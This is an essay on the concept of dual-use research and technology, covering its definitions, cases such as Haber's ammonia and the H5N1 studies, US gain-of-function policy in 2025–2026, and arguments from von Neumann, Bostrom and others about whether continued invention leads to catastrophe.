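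Biologists took up the term after 2001. Early that year, Australian researchers reported that they had unexpectedly made mousepox more lethal. In the autumn somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory, but he killed himself before any trial. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that experts review seven kinds of experiment before anyone carried them out. The committee still defined dual use in the language of arms control, as civilian technology with military uses.

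*Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) focuses more on good and bad purposes. It describes the dilemma of a researcher who wants to improve health but may thereby give others the means to kill innocent people. The researcher's good intentions do not solve the dilemma, because it comes from what other people might do. In the same year, an American advisory board on biosecurity proposed the category of "dual use research of concern". It covered research that could reasonably be expected to produce results that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel (equipment and supplies).

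The category's first major test came in September 2011, when laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin announced that they had made strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Supporters said the work would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature. Critics thought that a terrorist might copy the work or that the virus might escape. In December the biosecurity board advised the journals to leave out the details, and flu researchers then paused such work for about a year. In March 2012, after both teams had revised their papers, the board reversed its advice, unanimously for the Wisconsin paper and by twelve votes to six for the Rotterdam one. The journals published both in full.

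### Five definitions and four cases

Rath, Ischi and Perkins (2014), in *Evolution of Different Dual-use Concepts in International and National Law*, found four contrasts behind the term "dual use". Whether a use is civilian or military depends on who the user is. Whether it is peaceful or non-peaceful depends on its purpose, so an army doctor who vaccinates soldiers is a military user with a peaceful purpose. Whether it is legitimate or illegitimate depends on law and authority, so a government may do things that a private group may not. Whether it is benevolent or malevolent depends on what the user intends.

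Forge thought that any definition based on merely possible bad uses would cover far too much, so he proposed one that depends on circumstances. Under his definition, knowledge, a technology or an object is dual use if its main purpose is not weapons but there is a high enough risk that somebody will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that somebody will use it in an improvised one. He thought this excluded samples of sarin or smallpox, which people should simply lock up because they have no good use to weigh against the bad one.

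These five definitions often conflict. In 1909 Fritz Haber worked out how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and by 1913 the chemical company BASF was producing it in quantity. Fertiliser made from this ammonia now helps feed nearly half the world's people. Germany also used the ammonia to keep making explosives during the First World War, after the British navy cut off its imports of nitrate from Chile.

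Ammonia synthesis is clearly dual use if the term contrasts civilian with military uses, or peaceful with non-peaceful ones. If it contrasts legitimate with illegitimate uses, the wartime use no longer counts as the second use, because a state may lawfully make shells. The remaining illegitimate use is terrorists making bombs from fertiliser. Whether Haber's war work counted as benevolent depended largely on whether the person judging it was German. Forge's definition gives the strangest result. It covers BASF's first plant, but it treats the same process at the second as simply weapons work, because the German government paid for that plant during the war mainly to get explosives. Forge also considers the process too widely known to be worth restricting today, though countries such as Australia do regulate the supply of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser that bombers use.

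The H5N1 studies fit the contrast between civilian and military use badly. An army could not aim a contagious flu, and its own soldiers would catch it. Yet the Dutch government applied a regulation based on that contrast and required the Rotterdam team to obtain an export licence before sending its manuscript to an American journal. It granted the licence in April 2012, but the chief researcher challenged the requirement in court. Kanetake reports that the researcher lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court annulled that judgment because he had suffered no damage and the first court should not have heard the claim. The courts therefore never settled whether publishing a scientific paper can count as exporting a weapon component.

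The contrast between peaceful and non-peaceful fits the studies better, and the treaty banning biological weapons relies on it. But the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Dual use in biology and biomedicine* points out that basic research uses the same techniques for both purposes, so an outsider can hardly tell which purpose the work serves. Legitimacy does not help either, since both teams had proper funding and permission. The contrast between benevolent and malevolent captures the fear of terrorists but not of a leak. Forge's definition requires judging how likely somebody is to make a weapon from the results, which is close to the question that divided the biosecurity board.

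A kitchen knife is dual use by all four contrasts, because cooks, soldiers and murderers all use knives. Forge's definition usually excludes it, but includes it where an attack seems likely. His example is scissors, which become dual use at an airport's security screen and stop being dual use at the exit from baggage claim.

The last case comes from a 1994 article in *Nature* by Carl Sagan and his fellow astronomer Steven Ostro. They argued that anyone able to push an asteroid off a collision course with the earth could also push a harmless one onto a collision course. Because large impacts are so rare, they feared that misuse would be the greater danger, and they warned against building a deflection system too early. NASA has since shown that people can change an asteroid's orbit. In September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around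 a larger companion by about 33 minutes.

If dual use means having both civilian and military uses, asteroid deflection qualifies only if some army would want it. One might not, because an attack would take years, astronomers in other countries could watch it coming, and a large asteroid would kill the attacker's own people too. The wiki entry *Dual use* adds that people might divert an asteroid towards the earth by accident. A deflection mission that partly succeeded could move the point of impact from one country to another, even if everyone involved acted lawfully and meant well. Forge's definition considers how likely somebody is to make a weapon but gives no separate weight to how many people the weapon would kill, so asteroid deflection would have a weaker claim to be dual use than a pair of scissors at an airport.

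### Too much and too little

Critics' first complaint is that the term covers nearly everything. *Gaps in the International Governance of Dual-Use Research of Concern* (Millett, 2017) accepts that almost all modern biology could be misused to some extent, but says that only part of it lends itself readily to weapons. The words "of concern" are meant to pick out that part. A contributor to *Limits of Dual Use*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, agrees with critics that this narrower focus has led people to neglect less immediate kinds of misuse.

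The term also fits accidents poorly, because a leak is not a use. *Dual use in the 21st century* says official bodies disagree about whether misuse includes accidents. The World Health Organization's definition includes accidental misuse, while reports for the British Royal Society and the Dutch Research Council separate deliberate misuse from accidents. The UK Parliament's *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (2009) also counts only intended uses as misuse.

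A definition based on intent can miss a great deal of harm. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, many more than the anthrax letters of 2001. Most virologists think the flu that spread around the world in 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it was nearly identical to a strain from the 1950s. In 2020 ammonium nitrate exploded by accident in Beirut and killed more than 200 people. Some harm is neither an accident nor an attack. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) gives the example of digital contact tracing, which public health workers needed during the COVID-19 pandemic but which raised fears of lasting surveillance.

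Accidents and misuse are still worth considering separately because they need different precautions. Keeping a method secret may hinder a terrorist, but it won't stop a leak through a broken air filter, and it can make accidents more likely if fewer outsiders know enough to notice a mistake. But anyone deciding whether to do an experiment at all should add the two dangers together, since the disease harms the people who catch it however it got out.

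### Is a dual-use technology neutral?

The term "dual use" implies that a technology is neutral until someone chooses a purpose for it. Heidegger rejected this view for reasons that had little to do with weapons, but Marx's description of self-acting machine tools suggests a simpler objection. Although a knife is nearly neutral between cooking and murder, a machine built to make skilled workers unnecessary already favours their employers.

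The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that some technologies require particular forms of authority. His clearest example was the atomic bomb, which is so lethal that any society that has it must keep it under a centralised chain of command. Even a country that chooses not to fire its bombs cannot safely let every citizen decide what to do with one. Winner recognised that nuclear power is a less certain case. The secrecy and policing it needs depend partly on whether plutonium becomes a common fuel.

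Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, makes a related criticism of the usual way of assessing research, which is to multiply the size of each possible harm and benefit by its likelihood. He argues that this neglects the social setting, including how people stand in relation to one another. For example, a new vaccine could make a germ more attractive as a weapon to a government that had enough doses for its own people and knew its enemy had none. The same vaccine would make the germ less attractive if both sides had it.

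"Dual use" means only that a thing has two kinds of use. As a defender of the term can fairly point out, it doesn't imply that the two are equally easy or likely, but it also leaves out how easy or likely each one is, which is what we most need to know. Designers can often change the balance between the uses. The consultants of 1946 hoped to do so with denatured fuel, and engineers can still choose reactors that make it harder to divert plutonium. An official who thinks technology is neutral will look only at the buyer and may never ask the manufacturer for a different design.

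### Ranking by harm and ease

Asking how much harm something could do, and how easily, is more useful than asking whether it is dual use. The amount of harm depends on the worst misuse or accident that is at all plausible. Ease depends on how much skill, money, time and equipment someone who already has it would need to cause that harm. Millett's phrase about research that people can apply most readily to weapons is about ease, as is the biosecurity board's requirement that others could "directly" misapply the results.

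Knives are easy to misuse but kill few people at a time. Fertiliser bombs are harder to make and have killed more than a hundred people in a single attack. A new pandemic virus could kill millions, but making one takes rare skills and a good laboratory. Steering an asteroid into Earth could kill even more people, perhaps everyone, but only a few governments could attempt it and it would take them years.

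Ranking things in this way can be useful even with rough numbers. England and Wales have about 250 homicides a year involving knives or other sharp instruments. Suppose that some line of virus research had one chance in 10,000 each year of starting a pandemic that killed ten million people. It would kill an average of 1,000 people a year, four times as many as the knives, though in almost every year it would kill nobody. A government that judged by experience alone would restrict the knives and leave the research alone. A decision to restrict the research should also take into account what would be lost, since the research might prevent a worse pandemic.

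The same reasoning supports Sagan and Ostro up to a point. Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a million. A standing deflection system could prevent that, but it would do more harm than good if its misuse were more likely to cause the same catastrophe. Searching for asteroids carries much less risk than moving them, and a good search would probably give governments years of warning in which to build a deflector.

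Neither measure is easy to estimate. The biosecurity board split twelve to six after reading the same manuscript. Ease also changes over time, because equipment gets cheaper and difficult techniques become routine, so an assessment that was correct when it was made can be wrong ten years later. Forge observes that officials who fail to stop one sale of a dangerous material can still stop the next, but once people know how to make a weapon, they know it for good. This is a reason to control knowledge more strictly than materials, and to do so early. If John von Neumann was right that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them, ranking is about the best regulators can do.

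### Research policy in 2025 and 2026

The United States government has abandoned dual use as its main category for dangerous biology. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace a policy on dual-use research that the Biden administration had issued a year earlier. According to Reason (2025), many critics wanted stricter rules and complained that the earlier policies had failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments, and that a panel set up under the 2017 policy had reviewed only a handful and allowed almost all of those.

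The replacement was due within four months but took more than a year. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that gain of function means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, so the term covers much harmless work. To count as dangerous, research must aim at, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily. It must also be capable of seriously harming society, for example by causing a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system or a loss of trade in an important farm product.

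This definition addresses some of the complaints about dual use. It applies to leaks as well as attacks because it is based on consequences, whatever the intent. It also considers the scale of the harm, though it puts much less weight on how many people could reproduce the work. Officials describe it as a shift from lists to risks. The older rules covered only a list of named germs, which made them predictable but left out new dangers. Under the new approach, scientists have to judge whether their work could have such consequences, and those who fail to report work that could may lose federal funding for up to five years.

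An agency may fund a borderline project only if an independent body reviews it and finds that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research. The government gave itself 90 days to create this body and 120 days, until mid-November, to issue detailed guidance. Until both exist, projects that NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes as potentially dangerous remain paused. The ban covers only federal money, though a working group will consider rules for private research. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, but the White House will set up a group to monitor the overlap between biology and artificial intelligence. NIH, the government's main funder of medical research, is drafting a separate policy on laboratory safety.

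The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who campaigns against risky research on viruses, welcomed the ban. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he notes that most of the seven categories go back to the National Research Council's 2004 report, and he interprets them as ruling out experiments like the H5N1 studies. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are too broad and will make it harder to prepare for outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

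SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. In September, *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the think tank RAND, urged agencies to adopt objective criteria. This may be hard, since a criterion that any two reviewers would apply the same way tends to turn back into a list.

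European governments still use the term dual use, but increasingly to describe research they want to fund. The European Union's main research programme for 2021 to 2027 accepts only projects with civil applications, and many German universities have clauses committing them to peaceful research. Altiorem's *The growth of dual-use by design research in Europe* summarises a paper from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI on how rearmament is changing this civilian focus. More money now goes to research designed from the outset for both civilian and military use. Forge's definition would not obviously cover such projects, because it applies only where weapons are not the main purpose, and weapons are half the purpose of these projects.

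## Does continued invention lead to catastrophe?

In *Can We Survive Technology?*, a *Fortune* essay, von Neumann (1955) argued that nobody can tell useful research from dangerous research and keep the two apart for long enough to matter. Governments that fund dual-use research and governments that restrict it both assume that someone can. Von Neumann had helped design the atomic bomb and was by then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

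### Running out of room

Von Neumann's argument began with the size of the earth. Since the eighteenth century, industry had made energy cheaper, machines easier to control and communication faster. Because human habits and reaction times largely fix how long things take, people used these gains to do bigger things in the same time rather than the same things in less time, and each decision affected a larger area. Until the twentieth century, there was empty or weakly governed territory to expand into. By 1940 the countries of continental western Europe were too small to survive a serious military defeat. Von Neumann expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900.

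After weapons, John von Neumann turned to the climate. He noted that carbon dioxide from industry might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He thought governments would be able to change the climate deliberately within a few decades, for instance by spreading a thin layer of coloured matter on polar ice to melt it. A government that did this to improve its own weather might spoil the weather a quarter of the way round the globe. The same knowledge could be used for climatic warfare. He concluded that the more useful such techniques were, the more they could destabilise the world.

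He therefore rejected the idea of banning whichever technology looked worst. The sciences are so intertwined that in the long run only a complete halt would work. Military secrecy seldom kept a subject separate for more than about five years, while a division between useful and harmful subjects would have to last permanently. Anyone who broke a ban would also gain an advantage, so an authority would have to enforce it everywhere, and such an authority could exist only in a world that had already solved its main problems. He also thought that industrial civilisation would accept such a restraint only after the disaster had happened.

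His forecasts have a mixed record. He expected energy to be almost free by now, which it isn't, and the climatic warfare he predicted hasn't happened. Governments have also banned some technologies with fair success, including the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals, and no army depended on them.

### The argument in five premises

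Von Neumann did not claim that catastrophe was certain, but his essay supplies most of an argument that it is:

1. People will go on inventing.
2. Continued invention will at some point give people the means to destroy civilisation or humanity.
3. Nobody can keep the dangerous knowledge apart from the useful knowledge for long.
4. Once the means exist, there is some chance every year that someone will use them or set them off by accident.
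5. That yearly chance will never fall fast enough to prevent the catastrophe from becoming practically certain in the end.

As most writers state it, the self-destruction argument concerns only the means of destruction, so it needs only the first three premises. An argument that those means lead to actual destruction also needs the other two, which writers often leave unstated.

Few people doubt that invention will continue for some time. A major war or a long decline in population might stop it, but neither would be a good way to avoid catastrophe.

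It is less certain that someone will invent a means of total destruction. Nothing in physics guarantees that one exists, or that it would be easy to use. The destructive power that governments keep can also shrink. The explosive power of the American nuclear arsenal peaked around 1960 and had fallen by almost nine-tenths by the mid-1990s, partly because accurate missiles do not need enormous warheads.

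In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) defines the Friendly World Hypothesis as the view that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. He believed this for most of his life but now has doubts, partly because intuition is a poor guide. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said that the atomic bomb would never go off and that he spoke as an expert in explosives.

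Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so once their chemists learned to start a fire, it could spread across the whole desert. The danger would have seemed absurd until they understood the chemistry. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks known physics rules out such a discovery, though it is no evidence that there is one to be made on Earth.

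Von Neumann was largely right that people cannot keep dangerous knowledge to themselves. But knowing how to make a weapon is often not enough to make one. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, who designed nuclear weapons for the United States, thought a crude bomb would be quite simple to make for anyone who had the plutonium. Hardly anyone has plutonium, because producing it takes a reactor and a chemical plant, which inspectors can look for. Knowledge of how to build the bomb spread long ago, yet most governments and all terrorist groups still lack one. A weapon that needed no rare material would be much harder to contain.

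### An urn with a black ball in it

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He supposes that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered this in September 1933, when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government might have closed every physics department, but the unemployed physicists would have wondered about the reason, and some would have guessed it. After a few cities had been destroyed, the police might have confiscated glass and executed people who kept any. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another.

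Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. He thinks humanity has so far avoided a black ball through luck rather than wise policy.

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, the police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary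 widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation need not mean extinction. Bostrom defines it as at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (the Second World War killed about 3 per cent), or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a world can be vulnerable:

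- In "easy nukes" (Type 1), mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual carries it out. What matters is ease and harm together. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small atomic bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.
- In "safe first strike" (Type 2a), powerful states have strong reasons to attack. Nuclear submarines are hard to find, so neither side can disarm the other by surprise. If someone learned to track them easily, whoever struck first might survive, and each side would have to fear that the other was about to strike.
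- In "worse global warming" (Type 2b), a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, which would warm by 15 or 20 degrees.
- In "surprising strangelets" (Type 0), a technology has a hidden danger and its makers go ahead in the belief that it is safe. His example is a physics experiment that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. He considers this extremely unlikely, but scientists do make mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

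Only the easy-weapon scenario depends on people with very unusual motives. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they may make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people today. But someone who wants to destroy a city may not be able to organise it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain and apparently hurt nobody.

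The word "sufficiently" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If governments dealt with a dangerous branch of biology by licensing a few dozen laboratories, we could say either that the world had never been vulnerable, or that it had been vulnerable and had now moved just far enough out of the default condition. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

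### Cameras and a world authority

Bostrom turns to surveillance after finding milder remedies too weak. He thinks halting all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. Delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones would help, but not if destruction remained permanently easier than defence. Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the danger from a weapon that was easy to make. He estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use such a weapon, might reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent, because some weapons would need only one willing person. Threats of punishment would not deter people who are ready to die.

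The remaining option is to stop such people before they act. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send a drone or the police. He estimates that if the tag cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output. Such a system takes years to build, and a black ball might allow only days of warning, so the system would have to be built beforehand and perhaps kept on standby.

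Domestic surveillance does not help when the danger comes from states, and might even make their wars worse, so Bostrom turns to global governance for that danger. Von Neumann had thought that an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban would be a sign that the world's problems were already over. Bostrom asks for less, since a single superpower that could impose safety on everyone else in an emergency would be enough for the purposes of his hypothesis.

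Bostrom says he is not judging whether all this would be worth it. The Panopticon could protect despots from rebellion, and if a sufficiently bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for ever. That would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, so these remedies replace one existential risk with another. Suppose total surveillance cut the yearly chance of devastation from 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent but carried a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of permanent tyranny. People would be in more danger than before. Nobody knows the real figures, but the case for surveillance depends on them as much as on the hypothesis.

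### What the urn leaves out

Inventors, unlike someone drawing from an urn, can sometimes see what is coming. The physicists who built the atomic bomb worked out before the first test that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, but points out that Compton presumably thought a risk of about that size was barely acceptable. A handful of men set this limit for everyone else, and with 2.3 billion people alive, it was equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths.

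Such scrutiny may have become stricter. CERN scientists once defended a physics experiment by arguing that its risk was at worst comparable to natural risks of extinction. According to *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), research centres on existential risk have made such arguments much harder to get away with.

Bostrom accepts that the plain urn leaves no room for foresight. He suggests imagining that the balls differ in texture, so that feeling them carefully gives some clue to their colour, and that strings tie some of them together. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors, all reaching in for money and fame. Foresight is then less useful, because one cautious inventor cannot stop the others.

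Nielsen adds that people seldom discover dangerous weapons by chance. They use a better understanding of nature to decide where to look, so they can also choose which areas to avoid. But an attacker who understood chemistry could go straight to the dangerous arrangements of molecules, whereas only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements have occurred in nature, and those at random. This undermines the comforting argument that if matter could destroy itself in some simple way, it would have done so in the past few billion years.

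A ball's colour can also change, because how dangerous a discovery is depends on the state of the world. A germ that would devastate a population without immunity may do little harm to a vaccinated one.

### How fast the risk has to fall

Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* (2026) describes nuclear weapons as an inescapable danger and says that "every second that nuclear weapons exist entails the risk of nuclear war". This is true, but whether a war is inevitable depends on how the risk changes over time.

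A constant risk of 1 per cent a year, as in the earlier nuclear example, leaves about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of avoiding it for a thousand years. A smaller constant risk takes longer to give the same result.

Now suppose that the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every 20 years. If it falls smoothly, the total future risk adds up to 0.01 × 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.29, and the chance of surviving for ever is e<sup>−0.29</sup>, about 75 per cent. If it instead halves abruptly at the end of each 20 years, the chance is about 67 per cent. Nearly all the danger comes early. If the risk falls smoothly, people who got through the first century would have a better than 99 per cent chance of surviving all later ones.

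Even if the yearly risk of catastrophe keeps falling forever, it may fall too slowly for people to survive indefinitely. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100 this year, 1 in 200 a century from now, 1 in 300 a century after that, and so on. The chance of survival is then about a half after 100 years and a tenth after 900, and it approaches zero over time. People have a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the sum of all the yearly risks is finite.

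Saying that catastrophe is inevitable is therefore a strong claim, because it means that nobody will ever reduce the risk quickly enough. Someone who gave that a 50 per cent chance, and otherwise expected the risk to halve smoothly every 20 years, should put the chance of indefinite survival at about 37 per cent. But optimists have to argue that the risk will fall quickly, because if it halved only every 100 years, the chance of surviving forever would be about 24 per cent.

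### Whether defence keeps up

People also invent protection, which is one reason to expect the risk to fall. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes two economic models of this. Charles Jones reasons that as people grow richer, each further purchase adds less to their lives, while staying alive remains just as valuable, so they spend a growing share of their money on safety. He finds that health has taken a rising share of both research and total spending. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, a larger economy can be more dangerous in any one year, but faster growth could still reduce the total risk because society would sooner be rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

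The evidence from medical care supports these models less than it seems to, because medical care mostly benefits the patient who gets it. Protection against a war or a pandemic also benefits people who didn't pay for it, so everyone has a reason to let others pay. As Nielsen points out, markets supply too little of this kind of protection.

Defence also has to arrive in time. Von Neumann worried that a small advance in nuclear weapons could decide a war before anyone had devised a countermeasure. In 2020 scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines extraordinarily fast, in under a year, but the virus had spread around the world in about three months.

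### What a year of science is worth

The benefits of invention may be worth some added danger, and Clancy, an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate how much. He compared the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. The danger in his model comes from small groups learning to engineer deadly viruses, beginning around 2038, in a period he calls the time of perils. A pause would delay this period by a year, but it would also delay the benefits of science.

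He starts with a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild. Let *d* be the extra chance of dying in each year of the time of perils. A year of science exposes both descendants to one more year of that danger, an expected loss of 2*d* of a lifetime. It also makes the grandchild's life about 0.125 per cent better through higher income and 0.261 per cent better through longer life. The gains equal the loss when *d* is about 0.2 per cent.

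The full model is less favourable to science in some ways. Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 74 years to benefit the average person (20 to become technology and 54 to spread around the world), while an engineered virus would reach everyone almost at once. A year without science lowers later incomes by about 0.25 per cent. He attributes about 56 per cent of the gains in life expectancy to science. He also assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world will change too much for past trends to be a guide, so distant benefits count for less. Under these assumptions, science is worth having unless an extra 0.13 to 0.15 per cent of people die every year during the time of perils. The upper figure is equivalent to about one and a half times the global death toll of COVID-19 in 2021, every year.

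To estimate the actual danger, Clancy used a forecasting tournament of specialists and superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events in the near future. The superforecasters' answers implied an extra yearly death rate of 0.0021 per cent, and those of 14 biosecurity specialists implied 0.0385 per cent. Both are far below the break-even point, so the benefits of science far outweigh its harms as long as civilisation survives.

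Extinction makes the answer much less clear. Clancy derived a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 625,000 from the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 4,375 from the specialists'. Whether a pause is better then depends on the value of the future that extinction would destroy. On the specialists' figures, a pause is better if that future is worth more than roughly 95 to 470 years of life for today's world population. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is between 19,000 and 91,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but someone who expects humanity to flourish for a million years should favour the pause on either forecast. *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* takes the opposite view, that people should accept such dangers for the sake of cures and prosperity now. Quillette readers who agree are in effect giving the distant future very little weight.

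The model leaves out artificial intelligence and nuclear war, and its sample of 14 specialists is small. It also assumes that a pause would delay the danger, but if the necessary knowledge is already in print, stopping science for a year would delay only the benefits.

Even the more pessimistic forecast gives little support to the idea that catastrophe is inevitable. At a constant annual risk of 1 in 4,375, the cumulative chance of extinction from engineered viruses would take about 3,000 years to reach one half, and at 1 in 625,000 it would take more than 400,000 years. Both groups also expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to decline after 2050.

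### Silent skies

Some astronomers have looked for evidence in space. The galaxy contains more than 100 billion stars, many of them much older than the sun, yet nobody has found a sign of another civilisation. In 1961 the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner suggested that technical civilisations do not last and guessed that they survive about 6,500 years on average. Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan discussed the possibility in *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966).

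The number of civilisations alive at one time equals the rate at which they arise multiplied by their average lifetime. If one arose somewhere in the galaxy every ten years and destroyed itself after a century, only about ten would exist at any time, and they would probably never notice one another.

But self-destruction has to be almost universal to explain why we have detected no other civilisations. Suppose that 99 civilisations in 100 destroyed themselves within a century and the remaining one lasted 100 million years. The average lifetime would be about a million years, so if a new civilisation arose every ten years, the galaxy would hold about 100,000 of them. Sagan argued similarly in *Cosmos* (1980) that there would be millions if even one in a hundred survived its technological adolescence.

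Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord gave a different reply in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), arguing that the silence seems puzzling only because people multiply single best guesses. Suppose nine things must happen before a star has a civilisation, and the best guess for each is one chance in ten. The product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and an empty one seems almost impossible. But if each chance could equally well be anything between zero and one in five, several may well be tiny, and the galaxy is empty about one time in five.

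The real uncertainty is far greater, especially about how often life begins. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses realistic ranges, takes into account that we have detected no other civilisations, and puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53 and 99.6 per cent. The lack of detections is mostly evidence that life or intelligence is rare, and it tells us very little about how long civilisations last.

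### A century of failed predictions

The record of past warnings is more relevant because it at least concerns human beings. Palladium finds no widespread fear before the First World War that technology would end civilisation. Educated Victorians worried about running out of coal, but the public hardly noticed. The fear became widespread after 1918 and specific after 1945. People expected radioactive fallout to kill all life, and later they expected a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block the sun and ruin harvests. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned of exhausted resources and overwhelming pollution.

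The essay describes a recurring pattern. Careful thinkers show that some disaster is possible in principle, and then they or others vividly describe it happening within a decade or two. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest. This pattern is a good reason to distrust a vivid scenario with a date attached, but the cases are less alike than the essay suggests.

Ehrlich was wrong about the famines. Nuclear winter remains untested. Smoke from the burning oil wells of the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as high as some scientists had predicted, but burning cities might behave differently. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Palladium credits "the normal operation of industry" for reducing pollution, but also mentions that most wealthy countries began requiring cleaner equipment in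 the 1970s. If warnings about pollution helped bring about those laws, they did not fail in the way Ehrlich's did.

Most of these warnings predicted famines, poisoned land and ruined cities, which plenty of people would have lived to report. The reply that survivors can only observe a history in which they survived is therefore as weak here as it was for nuclear war. It does not help Bostrom much either, because at his threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population, most black balls would leave witnesses. No invention has yet killed people on that scale.

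Palladium concedes that the basic observation of 1918 was sound, because technology's power to destroy does grow, but it does not say whether the danger is five years away or five hundred. Neither a hundred years of failed predictions nor eighty years without nuclear war can settle that question. The record is compatible with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, which would make the chance of catastrophe over the next five hundred years about 39 per cent.

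## Can anyone steer, slow or give up a technology?

The yearly risk of catastrophe will fall only if someone can lower it, for example by keeping a dangerous invention out of use or preparing a defence before the invention arrives. Technological determinists doubt that anyone has that much control, because they believe that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The second claim can be true without the first. The contraceptive pill changed family life enormously, but it arrived when it did because one rich campaigner, Katharine McCormick, paid for most of the research. The self-destruction argument depends on the first claim, that technology develops by its own logic.

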